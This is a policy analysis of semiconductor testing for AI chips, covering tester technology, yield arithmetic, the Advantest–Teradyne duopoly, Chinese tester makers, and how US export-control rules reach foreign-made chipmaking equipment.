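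Scan tests check the chip's logic using the chains of storage cells that designers build into it. Suppose a defect leaves one input of an AND gate stuck at one. An AND gate should output a one only when both inputs are ones, so the tester loads a pattern that puts a zero on the faulty input and a one on the other. A good gate outputs zero and the faulty gate outputs one, so the result read out of the chain reveals the defect. Other patterns detect gates that work but switch too slowly, by changing an input and capturing the output one tick of the chip's clock later.

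The time this takes depends on the length of the chains. Suppose a chip has 10 million storage cells in 1,000 chains of 10,000 cells each. At 100 million shifts a second, the tester loads a pattern in 100 microseconds while the previous result shifts out, so 10,000 patterns take one second. A chip with ten times as many cells and ten times as many patterns would need 100 seconds if the number of chains stayed the same. Designers avoid much of this increase by building far more chains. Circuits on the chip expand a short pattern from the tester to fill them all and compress the results on the way out.

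Built-in self-test covers the chip's internal memory. The tester sends a command to start, and a circuit on the chip writes patterns into the memory, reads them back and records any failures. These memories have spare rows and columns, so the manufacturer can blow tiny fuses to replace a faulty row with a spare. To test a fast data link, the chip sends data from its transmitter straight back to its own receiver, so the tester doesn't have to run as fast as the link. These circuits move some of the work from the tester to the chip, but the tester must still supply power and clock signals, load patterns and collect results.

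The tester also records how fast the die runs at different voltages and which of its processing units work. Nvidia sells the H200 with 132 of the die's 144 units switched on, so it can use a die with up to 12 defective units. After packaging, final test repeats many of the earlier steps and also checks the connections between the processor and its memory, which did not exist at wafer test.

### Why AI chips take longer to test

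A phone processor spends about 30 to 60 seconds on a tester, while an accelerator from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H200's, can spend well over 20 minutes, according to Data Gravity's *The Chip Testing Bottleneck*, an essay for investors. A tester that handled one chip at a time could test 1,920 phone chips a day at 45 seconds each, but only 72 accelerators at 20 minutes each. The essay gives no source for its times, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

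AI processors take longer to test partly because of their size, since more transistors need more test patterns. A Blackwell processor has 208 billion transistors, 2.6 times as many as the H200, on two dies of about 814 square millimetres each. But large dies do not by themselves increase the amount of testing per wafer, because each takes longer to test and the wafer has fewer of them. On an earnings call in July, Teradyne (2026) pointed out that a wafer made with a given process holds roughly the same number of transistors whatever the size of its dies.

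Putting many dies in one package increases the total amount of testing. Teradyne reasons that a hidden defect does more damage when the die shares a package with others, so manufacturers test each die more thoroughly before assembly. The links between dies also need testing. According to Advantest's *Q1 FY2026 (Three months ended June 30th, 2026) Financial Briefing Q&A Summary* (2026), AI accelerators need broadly similar wafer testing to central processors (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in servers, but longer and more intensive final tests. This suggests that much of the extra test time comes from the package, not from the processor die alone.

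High power also lengthens testing. A scan pattern can switch more of a chip at once than any ordinary program does, so the chip may draw more power under test than in use. Engineers can limit the power by running the pattern more slowly or testing one region at a time, but both take longer. Manufacturers often test several phone chips side by side on one machine, whereas a large accelerator may use so many of the tester's channels and power supplies that few remain for a second chip.

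Advantest says its customers often don't know how long a chip will take to test, or how many separate test steps it will need, until they have finished the design and measured the first samples. On-chip compression and better testers save time, so the analyst Hideki Yasuda slightly overstated the problem when he said in a 2023 Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times that there was "no magic way" to slash testing time and that chipmakers could only buy more testers. Data Gravity estimates that testing has still grown from under 2 per cent of the price of a leading AI chip to between 5 and 7 per cent for the most complex packages.

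### How one faulty die wastes the good ones

Manufacturers accept that cost because a bad die is much more expensive after packaging. If each die works with probability y, and failures are independent, the chance that all n dies in a package work is:

chance of a good package = yⁿ

The assembly process can also fail, so the true figure is a little lower. The table leaves assembly out.

| Chance that each die works | 2 dies | 4 dies | 8 dies | 16 dies |
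|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 92% | 85% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.4% |

If a manufacturer assembles 1,000 packages of eight dies each, and 95 per cent of the dies are good, then 400 of the 8,000 dies are bad. Those bad dies spoil about 337 packages, and if the manufacturer cannot repair those packages, it also loses about 2,290 good dies.

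Wafer test reduces the loss by raising y before assembly. Suppose only 70 per cent of the dies on a wafer work, and the tester catches a fraction c of the bad ones without rejecting any good ones. Among the dies that pass, the share that work is:

y = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − c))

With no wafer test, y is 70 per cent and only 6 per cent of eight-die packages work. If the tester catches 90 per cent of bad dies, y rises to 95.9 per cent and 71 per cent of packages work. If it catches 99 per cent, y is 99.6 per cent and 97 per cent of packages work. Going from 90 to 99 per cent catches only 27 more bad dies per 1,000 on the wafers but saves about a quarter of the packages. A factory with poor wafer testing could still make AI chips, as long as final test caught the failures, but it would waste much more memory and packaging capacity.

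Real losses are usually smaller than the formula implies. Defects tend to cluster, so bad dies may end up in the same packages. A manufacturer can also sometimes switch off a faulty unit and sell the package as a cheaper product. Data Gravity says one defective die can scrap a package worth more than $50,000. That figure is within the range it gives for the price of an AI chip, so the lost manufacturing cost is probably much lower.

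### Memory testers

A memory chip consists mostly of billions of identical cells, so it needs a different kind of tester. A processor tester plays back long, irregular patterns stored in advance, while a memory tester generates regular patterns by rule. It might write a zero to every cell, then go through the cells in order, reading each zero and replacing it with a one, then go through them again in reverse. Such sequences find cells that are stuck or that change when a neighbour does. The tester records the address of each failure and calculates which spare rows and columns can replace the bad ones. Because each memory chip sells for little, manufacturers test many at once.

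High-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs logic tests as well as memory tests, because each stack sits on a base die, a logic chip that passes data between the memory layers and the processor. Teradyne says that its Magnum memory testers can also test logic, so a memory maker can use the same machine for both jobs. Like a package, a stack works only if every part of it works. If each layer has a 99 per cent chance of working, 89 per cent of 12-layer stacks work and 85 per cent of 16-layer stacks do. Data Gravity estimates that HBM3E, the type in Blackwell accelerators, takes about twice as long to test as HBM2E, which came two generations earlier.

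JPMorgan estimated that spending on HBM testers was split roughly equally between wafer tests and more complex performance tests, according to *AI growth brings new tests for semi-test duopoly* (2025), an Investing.com article. Advantest was ahead in 2024, but Teradyne released a machine that cut wafer-test time by 40 per cent and began to win back customers. Teradyne's revenue from testing DRAM, the type of memory in HBM, rose from $80 million in 2021 to $350 million in 2025, according to Futurum's *Teradyne Q4 FY 2025 Shifts the Narrative to Data Center*.

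### Market shares

The industry calls machines that test processors and other logic-based chips "system-on-chip" (SoC) testers and counts memory testers separately. The table shows market estimates for 2025, from Advantest's *FY2025 (Period Ended March 31st, 2026)* (2026), and both companies' sales for April to June 2026. Advantest's sales figures come from its *Q1 FY2026 (Three months ended June 30th, 2026)* (2026), converted at 159 yen to the dollar, and Teradyne's come from Futurum's *Teradyne Q2 FY 2026 Doubles Semiconductor Test Revenue on AI Compute*.

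| Type of tester | World market, 2025 | Advantest's share, 2025 | Advantest sales, April–June 2026 | Teradyne sales, April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoC | $6.9 billion | 66% | $1,633 million | $843 million |
| Memory | $2.1 billion | about 60% | $302 million | $212 million |
| Both | $9.0 billion | about 65% | $1,935 million | $1,055 million |

Teradyne made 34 per cent of the two companies' combined SoC tester sales in that quarter and 41 per cent of their combined memory tester sales. These shares may be slightly overstated, because Teradyne's figures appear to include services that Advantest reports separately. Quartr's *Teradyne (TER) Bank of America 2026 Global Technology Conference summary* (2026) puts Teradyne's share of the whole tester market at about 30 per cent. Added to Advantest's 65 per cent for 2025, that would leave about 5 per cent for all other suppliers. JPMorgan's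 2025 estimate was more cautious, at over 85 per cent for the two together.

Advantest's position is stronger still in testers for the largest AI processors. In June 2025 JPMorgan believed Advantest was the only supplier of testers for Nvidia's AI chips. The market for testing custom AI chips, which companies such as Google design for their own data centres, was more evenly divided, with 55 per cent for Advantest and 45 per cent for Teradyne. Teradyne has since started supplying testers for "merchant" processors, which a chip designer sells to many customers. It delivered its first such order in the second quarter of 2026, without naming the customer.

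These shares can change quickly even if no customer changes supplier. Advantest's share of SoC testers rose by about ten percentage points in 2025, largely because its customers were the ones buying machines for AI chips. Both companies expect to gain more share. Advantest thinks it could reach more than 70 per cent of SoC testers, and Teradyne is aiming for 35 to 38 per cent of the whole market. In a market of the size Advantest forecasts for 2026, both could reach these levels only if Advantest's share of memory testers fell to about 45 per cent and every other company sold nothing.

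Testers have been in short supply because demand is growing so fast. Advantest forecasts a market of $13.0 billion to $14.5 billion in 2026. It made about 1,000 SoC testers in 2020, aims to be able to make 5,000 a year by March 2027, and is bringing forward a plan for 10,000. Its contract manufacturer is starting up a second factory in Southeast Asia. The shortage affects every buyer, so it is a production bottleneck, like TSMC's packaging shortage in 2023, although Data Gravity calls the two suppliers a chokepoint because of it.

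### From Hewlett-Packard to Advantest

Advantest's main processor tester originated as the HP 93000, which the American company Hewlett-Packard (HP) unveiled in July 1999. HP's engineers developed it largely in Böblingen, near Stuttgart in Germany, and moved the tester's electronics into the test head, close to the chip. The Chip History Center, an online museum of the industry, credits the machine with bringing the price below $1,000 per pin in simpler versions and exceeding a billion bits a second in faster ones. Most high-end SoC testers were based on its architecture for years afterwards.

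The machine changed owners three times. In November 1999 HP spun off its instruments business as Agilent. Agilent then separated its tester business, which began doing business as Verigy on 1 June 2006 and sold shares to the public later that month. Advantest, until then best known for memory testers, bought Verigy in 2011 and now says it "staked the company's fortunes" on the purchase. A Japanese company therefore sells an AI chip tester with American corporate origins and German engineering, but that history alone does not bring the machine under US export law.

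Teradyne's history is more plainly American. Two engineers founded the company in Boston in 1960, and it developed the UltraFLEX, its main processor tester, in-house. Its Magnum memory testers came from Nextest, a California company it bought in 2008. Mergers also removed possible rivals. Verigy had agreed to merge with LTX-Credence, another American tester maker, before Advantest made its offer. LTX-Credence is now part of Cohu, a much smaller competitor.

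### Why customers rarely change testers

Each chip needs its own test program, which takes 6 to 18 months of engineering work, according to Data Gravity. The basic patterns of ones and zeros come from design software, so engineers can move them to another company's machine fairly easily. But engineers write the voltages, timing, pass limits and order of tests for one tester's software and hardware, and have to adapt and recheck them for another. Staying with the same supplier avoids much of this work. Verigy's software, for example, supported several generations of cards, so customers could reuse old programs as they upgraded.

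A new tester also has to give the same results as the old one. Engineers run the same chips on both machines and investigate every difference, a process they call correlation. If one machine passes chips that the other rejects, the chip designer has to find out which is right before using the new machine in production. Teradyne describes four phases in becoming a second supplier: getting an opportunity to compete, developing a working test, correlation, and increasing to full production. If all goes well, they take 9 to 12 months. Futurum's *Teradyne Q1 FY 2026 Earnings Credit Revenue Growth to AI Test Demand* reports that, according to Teradyne, a customer's first processor is the hardest and later ones go faster.

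The testers already in factories reinforce these habits. Foundries and outside test houses can spread the cost of a common tester over many customers. A test house with hundreds of V93000s can reassign machines from one customer's chip to another's by changing the cards and the interface board. A designer that insists on a different tester may have to wait for the test house to buy some. AMD, the American processor company, told Advantest that it used hundreds of V93000s (Advantest, 2018). Bloomberg reported in 2023 that switching was "extremely rare" because it can mean rethinking other equipment and retraining staff. In Glew Engineering's *Semiconductor ATE Supplier Reaches Huge Milestone*, a toolmaker recalls that Intel would not buy its new model unless the machine accepted the V93000's probe card.

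Testers also last a long time. Hutcheson (2024), in *Future Proofing Tools*, found that most machines in Advantest's 93000 line were still in operation, some with HP, Agilent or Verigy logos. The first is still working at a customer's site in Italy. This durability helps Advantest keep customers, but it weakens testers as a chokepoint because buyers can keep using the ones they already own. An old machine may still need new cards before it can test the latest chips.

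Developing testers is expensive for a newcomer. Advantest spent 78.1 billion yen, or about $520 million, on research and development in the year to March 2026, according to its *Earnings Forecast* (2026). A new company that won 5 per cent of the 2025 tester market would have had sales of about $450 million, less than Advantest's research budget. It could, however, start with testers for simpler chips, as Chinese tester makers have done.

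Teradyne's recent progress shows that switching is still possible. Its largest customers want two suppliers to reduce their risk, and they will pay for the extra engineering. But Teradyne began with a proven machine, experienced engineers and decades of contact with chip designers. Its 9 to 12 months is therefore the time an established supplier needs to win a willing customer. A new company would first have to build a competitive tester.

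### Probe cards, probers and handlers

More companies supply the equipment around the tester, and they are spread over more countries.

| Equipment | Leading suppliers |
|---|---|
| Probe cards | FormFactor (US); Technoprobe (Italy); Micronics Japan (Japan); MPI (Taiwan) |
| Wafer probers | Tokyo Electron, Tokyo Seimitsu (Japan) |
| Handlers | Advantest (Japan); Cohu (US); Hon Precision (Taiwan); Techwing (South Korea) |

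The two tester makers have close ties to some of these companies. Teradyne owns about 10 per cent of Technoprobe, and Advantest has partnerships with three probe-card makers. Testers, probers and handlers can each serve many chip designs, but a probe card fits only one pattern of contacts, and its needles wear out. A chipmaker can therefore stockpile testers for future products, but not probe cards for a chip it has not yet designed.

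## Whether China can do without imported testers

Chinese chipmakers still buy most of their testers from abroad. The two leading foreign suppliers held 80 per cent of the mainland market in 2024, according to a stock exchange filing by Seichitech, a Shenzhen tester maker (精智达, 2026). Japan and the United States could together cut off most of that supply without the Netherlands. Testers therefore look like a good chokepoint by number of suppliers, but they look weaker on the other conditions, because a factory can test with worse machines, or test less, and still get some working chips. A large AI chip programme also needs few testers.

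### What Chinese companies sell

Chinese suppliers' share of the tester market varies widely by type of chip. *直击2026湾芯展｜订单超全年营收两倍，国产半导体测试机厂商密集扩产* (陆, 2026), a Jiemian News report from a Shenzhen trade fair, gives the latest estimates. Chinese firms supply more than 85 per cent of testers for analogue and mixed-signal chips, such as those that manage power. They supply 8 to 10 per cent of memory testers and only about 5 per cent of the SoC testers that processors need. Two brokerage analysts, 张 and 罗 (2025), put the SoC share at 4 per cent in 2022, so it has apparently barely changed.

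The 5 per cent figure may be too low for 2026. Beijing Huafeng, which files as 华峰测控 (2025), estimated the mainland market for SoC testers at $800 million to $1.2 billion in 2024. Even if that market has since doubled, 5 per cent of it would be at most $120 million a year. Hangzhou Changchuan sold $267 million of testers of all kinds in the first half of 2026 (at 7 yuan to the dollar). Huafeng, a leader in analogue testers, sold about $170 million of testers in all of 2025, based on figures in *华峰测控切入SoC测试迎AI增量 自研ASIC加速突破* (2026) on the financial site 中财网 (CFi.CN). Unless Changchuan sells far more analogue testers than Huafeng, a good part of its sales must be digital machines, though many of those may test chips much simpler than AI processors.

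| Maker | Most relevant machines | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou Changchuan | D9000, for SoC and digital logic chips | On sale |
| Beijing Huafeng | STS8600, for SoC chips | Installed in small batches |
| Seichitech | Final testers for memory | First 9-gigabit machine delivered in 2025; 18-gigabit model in development |
| Seichitech | SoC and HBM testers | In development |
| Yuexin | TM8000, for memory | Approved for volume production by a leading customer |

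Changchuan has the broadest list of customers. Its sponsoring bank, Huatai United (华泰联合证券, 2026), names JCET, Tongfu, Huatian and Taiwan's ASE, which all package and test chips for other companies. But Changchuan also sells handlers, so the list does not show which customers use its testers or what they test with them. The bank claims only "partial" replacement of imports and concedes that Changchuan still trails the best-known foreign companies.

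Seichitech supplies CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker. In January and September 2026, Seichitech announced contracts totaling about $412 million, more than twice its 2025 revenue. But it may have made less progress in testers than these orders suggest. In June it was still developing its wafer and final testers, and its high-volume products for memory were mainly burn-in and repair machines and probe cards.

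### Where Chinese testers lag

In memory testing, the clearest gap is speed, because a final tester has to send data as fast as the chip's connections can carry it. Seichitech's first 9-gigabit machine roughly covers today's mainstream memory, but the next generation of mobile memory, LPDDR6, starts above 10 gigabits a second on each pin. Lu reports that Seichitech's 18-gigabit model met its main technical targets in the first half of 2026. In 2025, Advantest launched a tester that reaches 18 gigabits with ordinary two-level signals and 36 with three-level signals.

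Raw speed matters less for processors, because scan patterns load at perhaps 100 million shifts a second and a chip can test its own fastest links. In 2025 Huafeng was still finishing a digital module that runs at 800 megabits a second, which would be fast enough for this. Advantest's 256-channel Pin Scale 5000 card runs at up to 5,000 megabits a second. Chinese makers would find it harder to match the channel count, timing accuracy and supply of very large currents all at once and at a reasonable price.

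Much of that difficulty comes from the chips inside the tester. Huafeng's older machines use general-purpose programmable chips, which are easy to buy. A high-end SoC tester has to capture signal changes lasting picoseconds across thousands of channels, and Huafeng told the Shanghai exchange that general-purpose chips cannot do this. Advantest and Teradyne design their own chips for the job. China had no mature equivalent in volume production in June 2025, so its tester makers mainly relied on imported chips.

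Huafeng is trying to design its own chips for fast digital signals, power supply, measurement and precise timing, and then build a version of the STS8600 around them. It leaves one of the hard parts, a specialised silicon-germanium manufacturing process, to partners. The project will cost about $108 million and take four years, according to 中财网's *华峰测控7.6亿自研ASIC SOC测试爆发在即* (2026). Huafeng warned investors in its bond prospectus, *向不特定对象发行可转换公司债券募集说明书摘要*, that small design errors could affect the chips' performance and stability.

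Huafeng launched its existing tester, the STS8600, in 2023, and by autumn 2026 it had passed customer validation. Brokers expect larger shipments in 2027, according to 中财网's *华峰测控三季报高增 STS8600放量打开SoC新空间* (2026). Huafeng has also added active temperature control and system-level test functions suited to graphics processors (GPUs), which make up most AI accelerators, according to 中财网's *华峰测控8600测试机量产在即 AI+先进封装双驱动* (2026). Both articles summarise research by brokers optimistic about the company, so their dates may be too early.

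Xie Siyao, a director of Seichitech, told National Business Daily that Chinese makers have to develop, validate and deliver machines in much less time than their foreign rivals had (孔, 黄 and 王, 2026, *湾芯展”观察 丨 从“补空白”到“同台竞争*). Laboratory work alone will not close the gap, because some faults show up only on customers' production lines. A cutoff would probably help makers find and fix these faults faster, since Chinese chip designers would have to use domestic testers and put up with their problems. If the current projects run to schedule, China could have usable SoC testers in some numbers by 2027 or 2028, and one with its own custom chips around 2030. Both dates are much earlier than those forecast for Chinese EUV machines.

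### How many testers a million processors need

A million AI processors a year is a realistic scale for China. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) puts China's likely HBM output for 2026 at enough for about 600,000 AI chips, and the Samsung memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before the US controls at enough for about 1.6 million. The number of testers needed follows from the time each processor spends on one:

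testers = processors × minutes per insertion × insertions / (60 × productive hours a year)

An insertion is one session on a tester, such as wafer test or final test. The calculation assumes that each machine tests one processor at a time and works 7,000 hours a year, or 80 per cent of the time. Testing a million processors for 20 minutes each takes about 333,000 hours, which requires 48 testers. If each processor took 45 seconds, as a typical phone chip does, two testers would be enough.

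| Minutes per insertion | 1 insertion | 2 insertions | 4 insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| 20 | 48 | 96 | 191 |
| 60 | 143 | 286 | 572 |

The 20-minute test time is Data Gravity's rough figure, and a Chinese processor might need more or less. If only 70 per cent of the tested processors work, and every faulty one takes the full 20 minutes, a million good processors need about 68 testers. Many faulty chips fail within seconds, which would lower that number. Even 191 testers would be less than 4 per cent of Advantest's planned capacity of 5,000 a year.

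Such small numbers make testers easy to stockpile. A Chinese company that expected a ban could buy several years' capacity in one or two orders, if Advantest or Teradyne had machines to sell. Huawei and other Chinese buyers reportedly stockpiled HBM similarly, buying 7 million stacks from Samsung in the month between the announcement of US controls in December 2024 and the date they took effect.

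Small numbers also make testers easier to track. At 20 minutes a processor, one tester handles 21,000 processors a year, so finding ten diverted machines would expose the capacity to test 210,000. The suppliers know where they install their machines, and an official could plausibly check every large one. But a V93000 can test phone chips or AI processors, depending on its cards, and Chinese companies buy testers for ordinary chips too, so fifty diverted machines could go unnoticed among them. Officials might learn more by tracking the cards with the most channels and the power supplies with the highest currents, because a buyer needs both to switch a tester to large AI processors.

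### Machines already in China

China may already own enough suitable testers. Huafeng calculated that mainland China averaged 26 per cent of Advantest's sales over three recent financial years. If the same share of Advantest's 1,000 or so SoC testers from 2020 went to China, the country gained about 260 that year, more than five times the 48 in the example. Testers last for decades, so purchases from earlier years also count.

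However, many of these machines would be unsuitable for testing AI processors. An Advantest executive told the Taipei Times that when China became the company's largest market in 2023, most Chinese buyers were expanding production of mature chips. Silicon Semiconductor's *Teradyne marks 8,000th J750 Semiconductor Test System shipment* reports a J750 sale to V-Test, a test house in China. The J750 tests microcontrollers, wireless chips and image sensors, which are far simpler than AI processors.

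V-Test has since moved towards chips that are harder to test. In a 2024 filing under its Chinese name, 伟测半导体, it described new plants in Wuxi and Nanjing that would give priority to CPUs, GPUs and AI chips, among others. It expected high-end chips to bring in 88 per cent of test revenue at Wuxi and 94 per cent at Nanjing once the plants were fully running. If V-Test equipped the new plants with imported testers before a ban, China would have a reserve of suitable machines.

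Testing AI chips on existing machines would displace other work, because most of those machines are already in use. A tester that spends 20 minutes on each AI processor could instead test about 560,000 phone chips a year, at 45 seconds each. China would give up testing about 27 phone chips for every AI processor it tested. A government that wanted AI chips badly enough could accept that loss. It could also move the phone chips to Chinese testers and keep the imported ones for AI.

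### Old testers and foreign test houses

Older testers are slower on new chips. Suppose a current tester takes 20 minutes to test a processor and spends 10 of them loading scan patterns. An older machine with half as many channels would need 20 minutes to load the patterns and 30 minutes in total, so 72 machines would be needed to do the work of the 48 testers. If the older machine's power supplies are too weak to run the whole chip at once, testing takes even longer, and engineers may miss faults that appear only when the whole chip is hot and under load. As the machines age, breakdowns and scarce spare parts would reduce output further.

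Chinese designers could also send chips to a test house in another country, perhaps in Southeast Asia, that has the right machines. They would ship finished packages for final test, but wafer test would require sending the wafers abroad and bringing them back before packaging, which could add days or weeks to production. The test house would hold the designer's test program, which reveals a good deal about the chip. Any government with power over the test house could stop the work at short notice, so testing abroad would offer little protection if the allies were determined to prevent it.

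### Relying on system-level test

A Chinese manufacturer could also do more of its testing at the end of production, by running real software on the finished product. This system-level test needs boards, power, cooling and sockets, but not a tester's thousands of precisely timed channels. Testing a million processors a year for 45 minutes each would take about 107 sockets, each running 7,000 hours a year. China could probably build this equipment itself.

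System-level test comes after packaging, so a bad die wastes the good memory packaged with it. The table below shows the loss for a processor made from two dies and eight HBM stacks, assuming that 70 per cent of dies work and that the memory and assembly never fail.

| Share of bad dies caught at wafer test | Packages that work | HBM stacks needed for a million good processors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 16.3 million |
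| 90% | 92% | 8.7 million |
| 99% | 99% | 8.1 million |

Without wafer testing, China would need twice as much HBM, which is scarce there. It would use more than the whole Samsung stockpile, which AI Frontiers puts at 13 million stacks. Some wafer testing is therefore close to essential. But production with a tester that catches 90 per cent of bad dies needs only about 8 per cent more memory than with one that catches 99 per cent, so Chinese tester makers don't have to match Advantest to provide most of the benefit.

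A Chinese factory working without EUV may well make more bad dies, which would make better testers worth more to it. If only 40 per cent of dies work, the tester that catches 90 per cent of bad dies leaves 76 per cent of packages working, compared with 97 per cent for the better one. System-level test also exercises only the circuits that its software uses, so some weak chips would reach data centres and fail there. When a chip crashes while running software, engineers also find it harder to trace the fault to a particular circuit, which slows improvements in the factory's yield.

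### Memory testers may give more leverage

The case for a chokepoint is stronger in memory, where China needs far more machines. A million processors with eight HBM stacks each need 8 million stacks, and each stack contains many dies. HBM goes through more than 15 test steps and needs five to six times as many testers as ordinary DRAM, according to 中财网's *AI引爆存储测试需求 国产ATE迎来规模放量拐点* (2026), which summarises a broker's research. The broker expects China's market for memory testers to grow from about $690 million in 2026 to $2.2 billion in 2027 as CXMT and the flash-memory maker YMTC expand.

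A stockpile helps less when demand triples in a year. If Chinese makers kept their 8 to 10 per cent share, imports would have to supply about $2 billion of testers in 2027, and a ban that year could seriously delay new memory plants. But Seichitech and Yuexin are growing quickly, and longer waits for foreign machines already give Chinese customers a reason to try domestic ones. The forecast also covers all kinds of memory, much of it unrelated to AI. A ban would therefore probably harm Chinese AI chips most over the next few years, while CXMT is trying to increase its HBM output and domestic makers cannot yet supply enough of the right testers.

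### How testers compare with lithography

Testers are a much weaker chokepoint than EUV machines. China has no EUV machines and may have to wait until the late 2030s for its own. It already has many testers, and its own tester makers could replace some imports within a few years. Immersion DUV machines are probably also a stronger chokepoint than testers, even though China has stockpiled both. A chipmaker needs lithography for every layer of every wafer, so a few dozen spare lithography machines support much less production than a few dozen spare testers. A ban on testers alone would probably raise costs, waste memory and slow new designs more than it reduced the number of AI processors China can make.

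That judgement depends on figures that neither the suppliers nor Chinese companies have published. The most important is how many V93000 and UltraFLEX testers in China have the cards for large processors. Test times for Huawei's Ascend chips and for Chinese HBM would show how many testers China needs, and trials of Chinese and imported testers on the same wafers would show how many bad dies the Chinese ones miss. Huafeng and Seichitech withheld details of their research progress from their public filings, so outsiders cannot yet judge how close their best machines are to imported ones. If China has fewer than about 50 suitable imported processor testers, and domestic ones miss a large share of bad dies, a ban could limit AI chip production for several years.

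## When US law reaches a machine made abroad

Advantest is Japanese and ASML is Dutch, so a US ban on testers or lithography machines would do little unless it covered foreign-made machines. US law can reach many of them through the de minimis and foreign direct product rules. In December 2024 BIS used this authority to write two rules for foreign-made chipmaking equipment, but it exempted most sales from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands.

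### Four legal situations

Public debate often treats foreign machines as a single category, but the law separates them.

| Situation | Example | US licence |
|---|---|---|
| Exported from the United States | A machine built in California and shipped to Shanghai | Depends on the machine, the buyer and the use |
| Made abroad, and US law claims it | A machine that an American company builds in Singapore for a blacklisted Chinese chipmaker | Usually required |
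| Made abroad, and US law could claim it but exempts it | A machine that a Japanese company ships from Japan | Not required, though Japan may require its own |
| Made abroad with no US connection | A machine with no US parts, technology or production tools anywhere in its history | Not required, though an American who helps with the sale may need one |

Much of the allied supply is exempt from US control, partly because ASML, Tokyo Electron, SCREEN and Advantest have their headquarters in exempt countries, but also because BIS chose to leave them out. BIS could start controlling a country's suppliers without a new statute by removing that country from the exemption list, as some in Washington have proposed.

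### The de minimis rule

The de minimis rule depends on how much of a foreign-made good is American. The exporter adds up the "controlled" US content, meaning the parts and software that would need a US licence if they went to the buyer's country on their own:

US share = value of controlled US content / price of the finished machine

US law applies to most goods going to China if controlled US parts make up more than 25 per cent of their value. Suppose a Japanese machine sells for $10 million and contains $4 million of US parts, of which $1.5 million are controlled. The controlled share is 15 per cent, so the rule does not apply. With $3 million of controlled parts, the share would be 30 per cent and the rule would apply. A toolmaker near the threshold can replace an American supplier with a Japanese or German one, so the rule gives foreign companies a reason to buy fewer American parts.

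BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which contains both equipment rules, sets the threshold at zero for the machines and buyers those rules cover. One US-origin chip is then enough to bring a machine under US law, if the chip is on the control list. A separate clause does the same for certain immersion DUV machines that will make advanced-node logic chips, unless the exporting country has put such machines on its own control list. BIS noted in a footnote that Japan had done so in July 2023.

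### The foreign direct product rule

A foreign-made machine can fall under US law with almost no US content if US technology helped to produce it. There are several foreign direct product rules, each for a different combination of goods, destinations and buyers. A machine can have the necessary US connection in any of these ways:

- It is the direct product of certain US technology or software, such as an American company's design for an etching machine.
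- It comes from a foreign factory whose essential equipment is the direct product of US technology or software.
- It contains something from such a factory.

BIS added the last route in December 2024, for chipmaking equipment only. It is by far the widest, because almost every modern machine contains chips and almost every chip factory uses some American equipment. BIS told exporters to presume this connection. Under its "Red Flag 26", a listed machine with even one chip inside appears to meet the test, and the exporter has to resolve the question before shipping. To do that, a Japanese toolmaker would have to trace the history of each chip it buys, and few toolmakers could do this for a machine with thousands of chips.

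According to BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, testing equipment can also bring a foreign-made chip under US law, and the December 2024 text treats testing and packaging as part of a chip's production. A chip fabricated entirely on Japanese and Dutch machines could therefore fall under US law if the factory tested it on an American tester.

Besides the US connection, the sale must involve a destination or buyer named in one of the rules, and the exporter must know this or have reason to know it. Separate provisions then determine whether the machine needs a licence, and BIS wrote the exemptions for allied countries into those provisions. An exempt Japanese machine may therefore be subject to US jurisdiction without needing a US licence.

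Several other foreign direct product rules have no exemption for shipments from Japan, according to a guide published by the Japanese company Timewell (2026). One covers advanced AI chips. Another, from 2020, covers sales to certain listed companies, of which Huawei is the best known. Since BIS was willing to control Japanese companies' sales in these cases, the exemption for chipmaking machines looks like a deliberate concession.

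### The two equipment rules of December 2024

The rules took effect on 2 December 2024, and companies had until the end of that month to comply with most provisions. BIS explained that Chinese companies of concern had kept buying equipment made outside the United States that relied on US technology.

The advanced equipment rule covers the machines that matter most for making advanced-node chips, including the most capable lithography, etching and deposition equipment. It applies to any buyer in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, whatever the buyer plans to make.

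The footnote 5 rule covers much more equipment than the advanced equipment rule, but far fewer buyers. It includes most of the chipmaking machines that the other rule leaves out, including those under 3B992, a control number for test equipment. The rule is named after a footnote that BIS attaches to some companies on the Entity List because it believes they support, or could support, China's production of advanced-node chips. BIS published the designations in a companion rule, which added companies under China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore and revised 14 existing Chinese entries.

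Officials have some room to approve sales to footnote 5 buyers. They review an application case by case if an uncontrolled foreign machine does the same job, unless the buyer's entry sets a different policy. An American company shipping from Singapore can therefore argue that a refusal would only shift the sale to an exempt Japanese rival.

### Which countries are exempt, and on what condition

The 33 exempt countries are Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Iceland, Switzerland and every member of the European Union except Cyprus and Malta. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel all make chips or chipmaking equipment but are not among them.

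To qualify for the exemption from the advanced equipment rule, the seller must be located in one of the 33 countries and ship the machine from abroad, and neither the seller nor its ultimate parent may have its headquarters in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The exemption does not require the seller's government to restrict the machine, so it would still apply if Japan or the Netherlands approved every sale.

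Companies in countries outside the 33 are exempt from the advanced equipment rule only if their government has put the same machines on its own control list and applies the same licensing policy as the United States. In its discussion of the footnote 5 rule, BIS justified the easier treatment of the 33 by saying that their governments belong to multilateral export control groups and "have the authority to control" the key equipment. But having that authority does not commit them to using it, and several European countries on the list make little equipment of this kind anyway.

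The exemptions have remained in place so far. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024), shows that the list of countries was unchanged in December 2025. Timewell found in October 2026 that both equipment rules still exempted Japan, and Morrison Foerster's summary of the November 2026 chip rule mentions no change to the exemptions.

For footnote 5 buyers, the exemption depends on where the machine ships from and where the seller's parent company is based. It is also stricter than usual for control number 3B993, which includes some immersion DUV machines.

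| Machine ships from | Seller's parent is based in | Equipment that needs a US licence under the footnote 5 rule |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 33 countries | Anywhere except China or another arms-embargoed country | None |
| One of the 33 countries | China or another arms-embargoed country | 3B993 only |
| South Korea | Anywhere except China or another arms-embargoed country | 3B993, unless South Korea has an equivalent control |
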